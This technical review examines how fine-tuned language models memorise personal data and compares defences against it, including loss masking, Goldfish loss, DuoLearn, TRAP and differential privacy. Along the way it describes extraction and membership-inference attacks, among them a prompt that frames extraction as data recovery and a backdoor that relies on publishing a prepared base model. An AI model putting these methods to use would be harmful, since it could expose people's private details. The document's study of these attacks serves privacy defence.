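| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Hidden | 4 | 14.29 | 14.29 |

A model that can copy the code from its input has a low loss from the start, so it gets little gradient for storing the code in its weights. When the input doesn't contain the code, the model can lower the loss only by connecting the code with something else in the record, such as the sender's name.

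Trainers have a reason to prefer masking the loss to deleting text, because detectors can miss some copies of personal data. Suppose a customer types her phone number, the reply repeats it, and a detector finds the number in her message but not in the reply. If the trainer deletes it from the message, the model has to memorise the number to predict it in the reply. If the trainer keeps it in the message and masks the loss there as usual, the model can copy it from the message instead.

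The results for encoded codes are harder to interpret. One encoding wrote the code as a 14-digit binary number, and another wrote it as a series of fruit names, using a rule the model was never given. When the code was hidden at test time, exposure generally fell between the results for training with the code visible and training with it hidden. After 64 appearances, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B produced all 64 trained codes when given their encoded forms. But of 256 new codes, they decoded none from binary and only four or five from fruit names. They usually got the first digit right, so they had learned some of the conversion, but they must have mostly memorised which code belongs to which encoding. When an encoding appeared in another sender's email, the models usually produced the code that matched the encoding rather than the sender.

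So these models had stored the secrets, but the test with hidden codes recovered none of them because it did not supply the cue needed to retrieve them.

Exposure also depended on when the canaries appeared in training. In GPT-OSS-20B, with the learning rate (the size of the training steps) held constant, canaries that appeared eight times had a median exposure of 3.68 when they appeared in the first fifth of training and 13.29 when they appeared in the last fifth. With a learning rate that shrank towards the end, as is common, the figures were 8.76 and 1.32. In Qwen3-4B, even moving a separate group of canaries from after the tested canaries to before them raised exposure for 86% of the tested canaries.

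Schwarzschild and colleagues warn that low exposure in the visible condition does not guarantee privacy. Their codes were short and artificial, and each was a training target in the reply. The experiments therefore don't test secrets that appear only in the masked input.

### Names that appear only in the input

Szep and colleagues set out to study that case. They fine-tuned models on three collections whose tasks don't require anyone's name:

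- about 30,000 synthetic financial documents in seven languages, which the model sorts into 52 types
- 2,553 German pathology reports on bone and soft-tissue tumours, from which it fills in five fields
- 26,306 German discharge summaries, for which it writes the follow-up plan, with personal details in the target plan replaced by placeholders

In their true-prefix attack, the model receives the 50 tokens that precede a name and generates up to 25 more. On the hospital data, a completion counts if it is at least 90% similar to the true name. An enhanced version adds the name's first letter. The team also counted matches with any name in the collection, which they call cross-memorisation. The table gives the number of distinct names each model produced from the discharge summaries under greedy decoding:

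| Model | Correct name, given first letter: before | After | Any name in the data, no letter: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15 | 15 | 719 | 1,334 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22 | 25 | 558 | 1,236 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41 | 29 | 1,002 | 310 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 9 | 12 | 1,090 | 1,174 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 24 | 15 | 883 | 301 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 44 | 36 | 671 | 770 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 12 | 19 | 1,528 | 4,626 |

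"Before" and "after" refer to fine-tuning. The original models had presumably never been trained on these private records, so they matched names by guessing common ones. Fine-tuning raised the number of correct names in three of the smaller models and lowered it in the three largest. The counts also vary randomly between training runs. The rise from 25 to 91 correct completions in Llama 3.2 1B, reported earlier, comes from one of five runs, and the other four gave between 29 and 36.

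Other findings by Szep and colleagues also suggest weak memorisation. The number of times a name occurred explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the attack produced it. Names in letterheads were among the most frequent, but they were memorised only when the learning rate was ten times higher. On the synthetic documents, the attack recovered 10.0% of the personal details before fine-tuning and 11.3% after it.

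Part of the rise in the model's confidence on name tokens, reported earlier, may come from learning how German doctors write letters. The comparison can't rule this out because it includes no names from similar letters outside the training data.

Szep and colleagues also tried a prompt that presents the attack as a data recovery task. With this prompt, the fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B produced 17,725 distinct names, against 1,334 under the plain attack, and they infer that the plain attack greatly underestimates memorisation. However, the model produced 17,282 names with the same prompt before fine-tuning, so almost all of these matches must have a source other than fine-tuning, such as lucky guesses or names copied from the prompt.

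*Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) describes an attack with a built-in correction for guessing. The attacker wants a particular person's email address, city or date of birth and can see token probabilities. The attack collects many complete candidates and scores each one twice, after a prompt about the person and after a neutral one such as "The date of birth is". It favours the candidates whose probability rises most when the person is named, which removes the advantage of common dates and large cities. On models fine-tuned with medical and legal conversations, the attack recovered more personal details than standard decoding did, and even a little knowledge of the person's circumstances helped substantially. The training loss covered only the chatbot's responses, but some of the details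 may have been in those responses as well as in the users' messages, because Furukawa and Oprea assume a chatbot that remembers and reuses what users tell it.

### Did the loss cover the inputs?

Szep and colleagues' results bear on masking only if the loss skipped the input tokens. In that case, any leaked name leaked from context that was masked from the loss. If the loss covered the input tokens, the names were ordinary prediction targets.

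The paper states that names were absent from the training targets but doesn't specify which tokens the loss covered. The team used SFTTrainer, a Hugging Face tool that computes the loss on different tokens depending on the data format. When each example consists of a prompt and a completion, it excludes the prompt from the loss by default, according to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*. Mintlify's copy of the documentation explains that for plain text, it computes the loss on all tokens.

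Szep and colleagues probably excluded the inputs from the loss. They replaced names in the target follow-up plans to avoid training on them directly, which would have been pointless if the model had been learning to predict the same names a few lines earlier. The small changes in extraction are consistent with this, though they could also come from the training method, which adjusted only a few added weights. If the loss did exclude the inputs, the study offers some evidence that masked names leak, mainly from Qwen3 1.7B, and fairly good evidence that they leak little under greedy decoding. This agrees with the experiments of Boutet and colleagues, whose models seldom produced words that served only as context.

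### Four defences compared

Szep and colleagues also tested four ways to reduce leakage. The first, differential privacy, limits the influence of each record and adds noise during training. The second applies UNDIAL, the method with a fixed target probability, after fine-tuning. The third alternates the ordinary loss with the UNDIAL term on name tokens during fine-tuning, which makes it the closest of the four to token-level soft unlearning. The fourth, direct preference optimisation (DPO), follows fine-tuning and trains the model to prefer text with placeholders to the same text with names.

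These are the results for Llama 3.2 1B on the discharge summaries, with the number of distinct names in brackets:

| Method | Task score | Correct names | Correct names, given first letter | Any name in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.523 | 1 (1) | 25 (15) | 1,940 (719) |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.715 | 1 (1) | 91 (15) | 1,604 (1,334) |
| Differential privacy (ε = 6) | 0.699 | 0 (0) | 30 (11) | 161 (154) |
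| UNDIAL afterwards | 0.673 | 1 (1) | 31 (13) | 1,587 (1,103) |
| UNDIAL term during training | 0.677 | 2,006 (17) | 6,841 (142) | 5,388 (2,227) |
| DPO afterwards | 0.708 | 1 (1) | 31 (13) | 1,163 (1,009) |

On the discharge summaries, adding the UNDIAL term during training made leakage far worse than no defence and also lost task performance. Szep and colleagues describe this method as preserving task performance while retaining more personal data, which they attribute to conflicting objectives. Their description fits the synthetic documents better. There, the method scored 0.811 on the task, compared with 0.762 for UNDIAL applied after training and 0.792 for DPO, but the attack recovered 3,297 names, compared with 2,717 and 2,616. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.872 and leaked 3,601 names.

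The test design suggests another explanation. The team applied UNDIAL to 6,000 names and then attacked a different set, so the experiment measures whether suppressing some names protects others. UNDIAL preserves the relative probabilities of the alternatives to a suppressed name, which are mostly other names. Suppressing one doctor's name could therefore make a colleague's more likely. The 2,006 correct completions contain only 17 distinct names, which would fit a few senior doctors who sign many letters. If the ordinary loss did skip the inputs, the UNDIAL term was also the only part of training that acted on the name positions, so the defence itself may have taught the model to produce names there.

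This is a reason to test any suppression term on names it does not cover, but it isn't strong evidence against suppression during training. Szep and colleagues report only one run of this method per dataset and don't say whether it worked on the 6,000 names it targeted.

The differences among the other methods are smaller than they appear in the table. Averaged over several runs, the attack with the first letter recovered 14.0 distinct names after ordinary fine-tuning, 13.0 with differential privacy, 13.8 with UNDIAL afterwards and 13.0 with DPO. However, differential privacy consistently reduced matches with any name, from an average of 1,562 to 327. The results for UNDIAL on the synthetic documents are inconsistent. The main comparison lists 2,717 recovered names, but a breakdown by type of data lists 4,031, which is more than ordinary fine-tuning leaked.

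DPO succeeded most clearly with Llama 3.1 8B. Correct completions given the first letter fell from 48 to 3, and matches with any name fell from 5,469 to 18, while the task score dropped from 0.739 to 0.701. But before any fine-tuning, the model had 83 correct completions and 1,781 matches. A model that had not learned the hospital's names should have counts close to these. The much lower counts after DPO suggest that it taught the model to avoid names in general. Such suppression may leave the stored information in place.

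### Masking without labels, and with poor ones

Masking can also reduce memorisation without any sensitivity score. The Goldfish loss of 2024 drops a fixed share of tokens from the training loss, chosen by a hash of the tokens before them (a calculation that looks random but always gives the same result for the same input). Exact copies of a passage therefore lose the same tokens, and to reproduce the passage the model has to predict those tokens without having been trained to do so. Kosireddy and Lucas cite the original finding that this sharply reduces verbatim memorisation in models with billions of weights, with almost no effect on their performance.

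Apertus, an open model that Swiss institutions released in 2025, used Goldfish loss at a rate of 2%. At rate r, the chance that a string of m tokens loses at least one of them is

1 − (1 − r)ᵐ

At a rate of 2%, the chance that at least one token is dropped is about 64% for a 50-token passage. It is under 8% for the four tokens of Ingrid Falk's phone number, so the model would most likely train on her full number every time. A rate of one in three would raise her chance to 80%, but in the Code Quirks experiment a similar rate halved the share of tasks the model solved. Even if a token is dropped, it might be the last digit, which an attacker can find in ten tries. Dropping tokens regardless of content suits long passages, such as pages of a novel, much better than short secrets.

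Labels make masking far more efficient, but the detectors that produce them make mistakes. The best evidence on imperfect labels at a larger scale comes from work on capabilities. *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering* (Rathi and Radford, January 2026) removes medical knowledge from a model by filtering individual tokens during pretraining. Filtering tokens harmed other abilities less than filtering whole documents did, and it could tolerate noisy labels given enough training compute.

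That tolerance may not extend to personal data. Medical ability draws on facts from many documents, so a model that learns from a few missed tokens still has little of it. But a model can learn a phone number from only a few unmasked copies, and in the Code PII experiment, masking most of the private tokens still left many account IDs extractable.

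## Penalising tokens that the model predicts better than a reference model

A trainer can do without privacy labels by watching the model as it trains and restraining whatever it begins to memorise. This takes a second model for comparison, ideally one that has learned the same task from other records. The score of a token is the model's advantage over this reference:

s = log p_θ(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) − log p_ref(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

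Surprise Masking scores each token once, under a fixed public model. The score in this section measures how much better the model being trained predicts a token than a reference model does. It changes whenever training changes the model's parameters θ, so the trainer recomputes it for every batch.

Suppose a company divides its emails at random between two models, and Ingrid Falk's sentence goes to the first. After a few epochs, the two models might give these (invented) probabilities:

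| Token | Model in training | Reference | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingrid | 0.02 | 0.0005 | 3.7 |
| on | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| 555 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| - | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 014 | 0.40 | 0.001 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 2.1 |
| today | 0.20 | 0.22 | −0.1 |

Many of the company's phone numbers begin with 555, so both models have learned to expect it and the advantage is close to zero. A model can learn to continue with "014" only from Ingrid Falk's own email. Because the score is low for anything both models can learn from other records, it singles out her digits without anyone having defined a phone number. It would also single out an unusual phrase from the same email if the model had memorised it.

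Ustaomeroglu, Roth and colleagues, who developed the method TRAP, analyse the score when the two models learn from random halves of one corpus by the same procedure. The reference was not trained on the other model's half, so its loss there is a test loss. Averaged over all training tokens, the expected score therefore equals the generalisation gap, which is the test loss minus the training loss. For a single record, it equals the expected difference in loss on that record between models trained without it and models trained with it. One pair of models gives only a noisy estimate of this difference, but estimating it directly takes many models.

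### DuoLearn: learning some tokens and unlearning others

Tran and colleagues built the score into a training method called DuoLearn. They define it with the opposite sign, as log p_ref − log p_θ, so in their paper a low score indicates memorisation and a high score means that the model lags behind the reference. For each batch, the trainer does the following:

1. Compute the score of every token under both models.
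2. Select the 60% of tokens with the highest scores as hard tokens.
3. Select the 20% with the lowest scores as memorised tokens, leaving out any that score above a threshold τ = 0.
4. Update the model on the loss L(hard) − 0.8 · L(memorised), where L is the ordinary loss.

The other tokens do not contribute to that update. The second term is gradient ascent, which has no lower bound of its own, but the threshold limits it because a token leaves the memorised set once its probability falls below the reference model's. The model may then start learning that token again.

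The formula for L averages over each set of tokens separately, which makes the reversal stronger per token than the factor of 0.8 alone would. In a batch of 1,000 tokens with 600 hard tokens and 200 memorised ones, each hard token has a weight of 1/600 and each memorised token has a weight of −0.8/200, which is 2.4 times as large in magnitude. If only ten tokens pass the threshold, each one has 48 times the weight of a hard token.

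Tran and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 3,000 passages at a time from Wikipedia or from news articles (CC-news). They trained the reference on separate data, and gave the attacker yet another reference model. These are the results for Pythia 1.4B, where DP-SGD is training with differential privacy:

| Training | Wikipedia: perplexity | Wikipedia: AUC | CC-news: perplexity | CC-news: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
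| No fine-tuning | 10.287 | 0.503 | 13.973 | 0.512 |
| Ordinary | 6.439 | 0.985 | 11.922 | 0.857 |
| Goldfish loss | 6.465 | 0.981 | 11.903 | 0.862 |
| DP-SGD | 7.751 | 0.524 | 13.286 | 0.531 |
| DuoLearn | 6.553 | 0.485 | 12.670 | 0.460 |

On Wikipedia, DuoLearn loses 3% of the perplexity improvement that ordinary fine-tuning brings, and DP-SGD loses 34%. On the news articles, which are harder to learn, DuoLearn loses 36% and DP-SGD 67%. How much of the improvement DuoLearn loses evidently depends a lot on the data. Goldfish loss reduces verbatim copying but barely affects this attack.

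An AUC of 0.460 is no better for privacy than 0.5, because it means the attack ranks training texts below other texts more often than not, and an attacker who reverses the test gets 0.540. When AUCs below 0.5 are reversed, DuoLearn protects better than DP-SGD in three of the six combinations of model and dataset and worse in the other three, although Tran and colleagues describe its protection as slightly better. Its worst case is Llama 2 7B on Wikipedia, with an AUC of 0.440, or 0.560 reversed, against 0.516 for DP-SGD. Small differences mean little, since even the models without fine-tuning scored between 0.491 and 0.513.

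The strongest attack in the study is a backdoor. The attacker publishes a specially prepared model, waits for someone to fine-tune it, then uses the original version as the reference model. On GPT-2 and the news articles, this attack had an AUC of 0.911 after ordinary fine-tuning, 0.533 after DP-SGD and 0.499 after DuoLearn.

Without the reversed term, DuoLearn reduced the attack's success only slightly. When it used the model's own low loss, instead of a reference model, to identify memorised tokens, perplexity on test text rose during training, presumably because the method was unlearning ordinary predictable words. Some tokens stayed in the memorised set throughout training, so the model kept getting better at predicting them even though it was never rewarded for doing so. Tran and colleagues infer that a model can learn a token through its connections with other tokens, and that masking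 alone is therefore not enough.

All of this concerns membership in collections of public text. Tran and colleagues did not try to extract anything or measure personal data separately.

### TRAP: a penalty above a threshold

TRAP was designed with personal details in mind. The trainer splits the data into two random halves, trains the reference on one half in the ordinary way and freezes it. The model intended for release then trains on the other half, with this loss for each token:

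−log p_θ + w · max(0, s − ε)

The second term is zero until the model's advantage s exceeds the threshold ε, which is 0 in most of the experiments, and then grows in proportion to the excess. The token's gradient is therefore unchanged below the threshold and multiplied by 1 − w above it. A weight w of 0.5 halves the gradient, 1 cancels it, and 2 reverses its direction without changing its size.

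Take a token in a context that occurs only once in the data. As long as p is below e^ε · p_ref, its loss is −log p, which falls as p rises. Above that point, the loss is (w − 1) log p plus a constant. If w is 2, this rises with p, so the loss is smallest exactly where the two pieces meet:

p = e^ε · p_ref

With ε = 0, training thus holds the probability of "014" near the reference's 0.001. If an update raises it above that level, the penalty pushes it back down, and if it drops too low, the ordinary loss raises it again. With w = 1, the token's loss is flat above the threshold, so updates for other tokens can raise the probability further. With w = 0.5, the loss is still smallest at p = 1, so the penalty only delays memorisation, as any other fractional weight does.

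UNDIAL also trains towards a target probability, but someone has to choose which tokens to suppress and by how much. In TRAP, a reference model that was never trained on the record determines both.

Penalising each token separately also limits the probability of a complete value. If every token in a span of L tokens stays at or below the threshold ε, the model gives the span at most e^(Lε) times the probability that the reference model gives it. In the first table, the reference model's probability for the four tokens of Ingrid Falk's number is 0.25 × 0.95 × 0.001 × 0.1, or about 1 in 42,000. With ε = 0.05, the model can raise this by a factor of at most e^0.2, to about 1 in 34,000. With ε = 1, the factor is e⁴ and the limit is about 1 in 770.

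The bound fails if any token exceeds the threshold, and training doesn't guarantee that every token will stay within it. If "014" ended up at 0.40 and the other three tokens stayed at the threshold of 0.05, the model would produce the number about once in 90 attempts. A trainer can check for this after training, but only in the passages and contexts they think to check.

### What makes a model memorise more

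Roth and colleagues also used the score to study which training choices increase memorisation. They had three kinds of data:

- student essays with names, email addresses and other personal details labelled in the text (the publishers had replaced the real details with invented ones)
- synthetic files on job applicants, from which the model extracts an email address, phone number and postal address
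- published medical cases, each with an invented patient identifier such as ZYRA-4927, for which the model gives the diagnosis

For the last two, they tested memorisation by removing the file or case from the prompt. A model that has only learned to read files or diagnose patients cannot answer from a name or identifier alone.

Longer training almost always increased memorisation. In one set of 35 paired runs on the job files, the model at its best validation result gave the secrets of applicants in its training data, on average, 2.6 times the probability it gave other applicants' secrets. After further training, the factor was 112. Smaller datasets also increased memorisation. After the same number of epochs, the factor was about 5,500 for 20 applicants and 2.7 for 2,198. Higher learning rates increased memorisation even between models with the same training loss, and the researchers could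 not explain why. Model size had no consistent effect when training stopped at the best validation result.

A model has less need to memorise information that it can work out. In one variant, the answer was a portal number calculated from details in the file using an unstated rule. When the rule was simple, the model learned it and had memorised almost nothing by the time it reached its best validation result. When the rule was too hard to learn, the model could lower its loss only by associating each number with a name.

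The most troubling result is that small models memorised rare secrets more strongly when the secrets were mixed into easy text. The researchers put 20 examples with an unpredictable four-digit number among 2,000 ordinary ones. A model trained on the 20 examples alone reached its best validation result after one epoch. In the mixture, the ordinary examples kept the validation loss improving for about ten epochs, and each epoch was another pass over the secrets. The ratio of the model's probability for a secret to the reference model's was 66 times higher with the mixture than without it for a model with 70 million weights, and 15 times higher for one with 160 million. These figures are rough because repeated runs differed enormously. In a similar mixture of job files and medical cases, the effect was absent in models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, which learned the ordinary examples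 within an epoch or two.

This helps explain why Slack and Al Moubayed found that memorisation rose before validation loss reached its minimum. The bulk of the text determines when validation loss stops improving, and a phone number in an essay is a rare secret in text that is otherwise easy to predict.

### How TRAP compares with other defences

For the comparison, every method trained on the same half of the data and stopped at its own best validation result. Roth and colleagues measured leakage with four scores: the probability of the private span, the same probability adjusted for how confident the model is at each position, the span's rank among up to 63 decoys, and the advantage over the reference. They turned the AUC of each score into

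2 · |AUC − 0.5|

and reported the highest of the four. This is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, and because it ignores the sign, a defence gains nothing by pushing AUC below 0.5.

The table gives one setting per method, chosen from those with low leakage. Each cell shows the loss on held-out text, then the leakage. Without any defence, the losses were about 3.5, 2.28 and 0.012.

| Method | Essays, 70M weights | Medical cases, 1B | Rare secrets, 160M |
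|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout or weight decay | 3.48, 0.62 | 2.28, 0.90 | 0.0115, 0.98 |
| Goldfish loss, 1 token in 3 | 3.59, 0.52 | 2.34, 0.69 | 0.0254, 0.72 |
| LoRA | 3.36, 0.21 | 3.11, 0.24 | 0.0098, 0.17 |
| Differential privacy | 3.73, 0.17 | 3.93, 0.18 | 0.0497, 0.14 |
| TRAP | 3.55, 0.12 | 2.92, 0.24 | 0.0149, 0.08 |
| TRAP with LoRA | 3.37, 0.17 | – | 0.0084, 0.14 |

Dropout, weight decay and most other general remedies for overfitting had little effect on leakage at any strength that left the model usable. Differential privacy reduced leakage but harmed the model's performance much more. On the rare secrets, TRAP with LoRA brought leakage close to that of an untrained model (0.11), with a lower loss than using no defence.

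TRAP reduced utility on the medical cases more than the phrase "at little utility cost" in the paper's abstract suggests. The loss rose from 2.28 to 2.92, so the average probability per token of the correct diagnosis fell from about 10% to 5%. A milder penalty (w = 2) limited the loss to 2.64 but left leakage at 0.38. The trade-off was better with Llama 3.1 8B, where w = 2 raised the loss from 1.62 to 1.71 and left leakage at 0.30.

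On the essays, much of the benefit comes from LoRA, whose few added weights limit how much a model can store. Adding TRAP lowered leakage from 0.21 to 0.17, but a single score below about 0.17 on these essays could be due to chance. LoRA alone also doesn't require holding back half of the data. When the small model was trained on both halves with LoRA, its loss was 3.30 and its leakage 0.15, both better than with TRAP and LoRA together, though one of the four scores is unreliable here because the reference model also learned from part of the same data. With the 1-billion-weight model, LoRA on both halves leaked much more than TRAP with LoRA (0.36 or higher, against 0.17), so the small model's result may not hold at larger scales.

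The medical and rare-secret results are each based on 20 secrets, so a single score can reach about 0.26 by chance. The table shows that TRAP, LoRA and differential privacy all protect the secrets far better than weight decay does, and it shows the drawbacks of each method, but the samples are too small to tell which of the three protects best.

A trainer might prefer to remove risky sequences from the data instead of changing the loss. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier trained on an earlier fine-tuning run to predict which sequences a model is likely to memorise. Removing the riskiest 10% before fine-tuning Qwen2.5 1.5B eliminated almost all memorisation on three datasets and raised perplexity on similar text by at most 1.6%. Removing a random 10% did not have this effect. This method also discards every harmless word in the removed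 sequences, and each result comes from one run.

### When suppression gives the record away

The strongest TRAP settings pushed AUC below 0.5, as DuoLearn did. This happened on the larger model's essays, the medical cases and the rare secrets. Roth and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the penalty is stronger than necessary and suggest a smaller w or a larger ε.

The one-sided form of the penalty may be part of the cause. On text that neither model has trained on, each model will predict some tokens better than the other does, because they learned from different records. On a training text with w above 1 and ε = 0, the penalty acts on every token that the released model predicts better and on none that it predicts worse. The released model's average advantage is then lower on training texts than on new ones. A larger ε could make the averages equal, but training texts would still have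 fewer tokens with a large advantage than new texts do.

To use this, an attacker needs a model close to the trainer's reference model. Anyone with similar records, such as another hospital, could train one. Defenders should therefore report how far AUC is from 0.5 in either direction, as Roth and colleagues do.

### Attacks that neither method has faced

Tran and colleagues and Roth and colleagues each tested their defence against existing attacks, without adapting the attacks to get around it. Roth and colleagues note that they did not test an attacker who trains their own models to calibrate the attack.

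Newer attacks use token-level information that the average loss discards. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (Jawad, Xiao and Wu, 2026) takes the tokens to which the fine-tuned model gives the lowest probability and measures the share that it still predicts better than the original model does. On Llama 3.2 1B fine-tuned with synthetic clinical notes, this attack had an AUC of 0.735, compared with 0.675 for an attack that compares the two models over the whole text. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it identified 8.2% of the training records, while the whole-text attack identified 2.7%. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) similarly uses only the positions where the model's first guess is wrong, because fine-tuning on a text raises the probability of the right token there even when another token remains more likely. *Membership Inference Attacks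 on Sequence Models* (2025) improves on the average loss by using correlations between the losses of different tokens.

Jawad and colleagues count the tokens that the model predicts better than the reference model, regardless of how much better. DuoLearn reverses training on at most a fifth of the tokens in a batch, so the model could keep a small advantage on many of a text's other tokens. A count would detect this, but an average might miss it. Against TRAP, an attacker could look for texts where the count is suspiciously low. Neither possibility has been tested, and the only defence Jawad and colleagues tried was differential privacy.

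*Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) leaves open whether a defence that changes training can hide the traces of memorisation without ruining the model, or whether learning from data always reveals something about that data.

### Choosing the reference, and secrets that it shares

The original model, before fine-tuning, works badly as a reference, although it needs no extra training and leaves all the data for fine-tuning. Roth and colleagues found it the worst of the references they tried on the essays, because the fine-tuned model predicts everything it has learned from fine-tuning better than the original does, so the penalty falls on all of it. The model became less useful and memorised nearly as much as without a defence. In tests by Tran and colleagues, this reference also led to a much larger loss of performance, though it did lower the membership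 risk.

*Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Diffusion Language Models* (2026) offers a possible explanation. The paper compares token losses before and after fine-tuning in a model that generates text by filling in hidden tokens. The tokens whose loss fell most were often poor evidence that a text was in the training data. If ordinary language models behave the same way, the tokens they predict much better than an untuned reference are mostly the vocabulary of the field, so a method that penalises the highest-scoring tokens will mostly penalise that vocabulary.

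Training two models side by side, and penalising each on tokens it predicted better than the other, did not work well either. On the essays, leakage fell from 0.71 to 0.46 with the small model but did not fall with the larger one. If both models memorise the same tokens at the same rate, neither predicts them better than the other, so neither is penalised.

The reference model should learn the same task from separate records, which are then unavailable for training the released model. TRAP sets aside half the data for the reference model. That may be more than necessary, since DuoLearn's perplexity improved only a little when Tran and colleagues increased the reference model's training data from 1,000 to 3,000 samples. They did not report whether a reference model trained on fewer samples protects privacy as well. The reference model also has no privacy protection of its own, so the trainer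 has to keep it from leaking its training records.

The most serious gap concerns secrets that occur in both halves. Suppose Ingrid Falk's file and her brother's both contain her number and fall into different halves. The reference then learns the number too. If it gives "014" a probability of 0.4, the released model can rise to 0.4 before the penalty begins, and the bound on the whole number is equally useless. If a secret has n copies and each goes to a random half, the chance that they all end up together is

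2^(1 − n)

The chance that a random split puts all copies of a secret in the same half is 1/2 for two copies and 1/512 for ten. In the Code PII experiment on Surprise Masking, each secret appeared 100 times, and a random split would have put copies of every secret in both halves. This penalty is therefore most likely to miss the most repeated secrets, which are also the easiest to extract.

Roth and colleagues avoided the problem by using secrets that each occur in only one half. They warn about it for a variant in which each round's released model becomes the next round's reference, because the penalty does not act on a shared value that the reference has memorised. A hospital could reduce the risk by keeping all of a patient's records in the same half, but that would not catch the number in the brother's file. To catch it, the trainer has to search both halves for shared names and numbers,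 which again requires a detector.

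## Adding differential privacy to token scores

None of the scoring methods so far limits what a model can learn from a private token that the score missed. Differential privacy does, because it bounds the influence of a whole record, whatever the record contains. A randomised training procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible trained models,

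Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Suppose an attacker has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing Ingrid Falk's last four digits from a model trained without her email. With ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.4, so training on her email can raise that chance to at most 7.4 in 10,000, plus δ. Trainers set δ to a tiny value such as 10⁻⁶.

The usual way to train a network with this guarantee is DP-SGD, differentially private stochastic gradient descent. At each step the trainer does the following:

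1. Draw a random batch of records.
2. Compute the gradient gᵢ of each record separately.
3. Clip it by multiplying it by min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖), so that its length never exceeds C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate, and divide by the batch size.
5. Update the model with the result.

Removing one record changes the sum in step 4 by at most C, and the noise hides a change of that size. Each step still reveals a little, so the trainer keeps an account. The common Rényi method computes a cost αₖ(λ) for step k at each order λ > 1, adds up the costs and converts the total:

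ε = min over λ of [ Σₖ αₖ(λ) + log(1/δ)/(λ − 1) ]

The noise added by DP-SGD lowers the model's performance. In the DuoLearn and TRAP comparisons, DP-SGD usually reduced performance more than the token penalties did, though the loss was small on the German discharge summaries.

### What a record-level guarantee leaves out

The guarantee applies to one record at a time. If a secret occurs in k records, the factor e^ε becomes e^(kε), and δ grows as well. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a Google model with a billion parameters, trained with differential privacy from the start. Its guarantee is ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, and repeated copies of a sequence count as separate records. Some documents appear up to seven times in the training mixture. For a secret in one of them, the factor could reach e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, which is too large for the guarantee to provide meaningful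 protection.

Sinha and McKenna (2025) acknowledge in Google's announcement of the model that if a fact occurs in a single sequence, the model "essentially does not know that fact", but if many sequences contain it, the model can generally supply it. They consider a per-user guarantee better when the data show who wrote each text. Such a guarantee would cover all of Ingrid Falk's own emails together, but not her number in her brother's file.

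Google's team tested VaultGemma on about a million training samples and detected no memorisation. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi used a harder test of about 14,500 passages that each occur at least five times in the Pile. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly. The larger Gemma 2 2B, trained on the same data mixture without differential privacy, completed 10.9%. Diwan and colleagues could not check which passages were in VaultGemma's training data, and they report no false-positive rate on unseen text. However, one completion was the second half of a cryptographic hash, which no model could guess without having seen it.

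Private fine-tuning also does not remove what the model memorised earlier. VaultGemma avoids this problem by adding noise throughout training, but this lowers its benchmark results to near those of GPT-2, a model from 2019.

### Protecting only the marked tokens

Most of an email is harmless, so hiding the influence of every word seems wasteful. In *Selective Differential Privacy for Language Modeling*, Shi, Cui and colleagues (2021) keep the inequality but change which datasets count as neighbours. A policy function, in practice a detector, labels each token private or public. Two datasets are neighbours if they differ only in one record's private tokens, such as "My ID is 123" and "My ID is 456". "Hello there" and "Hi there" contain nothing private, so the guarantee doesn't hide the difference between them.

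Shi and colleagues worked with recurrent networks, which carry a hidden state from one token to the next. After the network reads a private token, its hidden state contains private information and affects later predictions. Adding noise only where the private token is the target would not be enough, so they add noise to the hidden state as well as to the gradients. On Wikipedia text with all digits treated as private, their method reached a perplexity of 160 at ε ≈ 4.9, compared with 306 for DP-SGD at a similar ε and 61 without privacy.

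*Just Fine-tune Twice* extends the idea to modern language models in two phases. The trainer first replaces the marked tokens with a placeholder and fine-tunes in the ordinary way, leaving the placeholders out of the loss. The second phase fine-tunes the same model on the original text with DP-SGD. These are the perplexities for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, where ordinary fine-tuning reached 20.48 and DP-SGD alone 27.05:

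| Detector tier | Tokens marked | After phase 1 | After phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low entity | 11.3% | 22.50 | 21.86 |
| High entity | 16.4% | 24.32 | 22.55 |
| Low contextual | 34.8% | 37.90 | 25.62 |
| High contextual | 45.0% | 54.29 | 27.19 |

In the first phase, the model learns the field's language without noise, so it has less to learn in the second. This advantage disappears when the detector marks nearly half of the text.

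The second phase satisfies ordinary differential privacy for each record, but the first does not, because it trains on the unmarked words without noise. Together, the phases satisfy only selective differential privacy, and the proof assumes that the detector finds every private token. An ε of 2.58 here is therefore not comparable with the same ε for DP-SGD.

Zhao, Li and Wang (2022) point out in *Provably Confidential Language Modelling* that selective privacy gives no bound (ε is infinite) for a secret the detector misses, while plain redaction already achieves ε = 0 if the detector is perfect. They planted canaries 20 times each and trained with the recurrent method of Shi and colleagues. Once the detector missed anything, exposure was about as high as without protection.

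I think the second half of the objection is too strong, because redaction also prevents the model from learning anything from the private tokens.

In the table, the second phase recovers much of that loss when the detector marks a third of the text. *Just Fine-tune Twice* proposes adding light noise in the first phase, scaled to the detector's estimated miss rate. This kept exposure low for a canary deliberately left undetected. The calculation treats misses as random, but a detector's errors tend to cluster, so the paper calls the resulting ε an empirical estimate.

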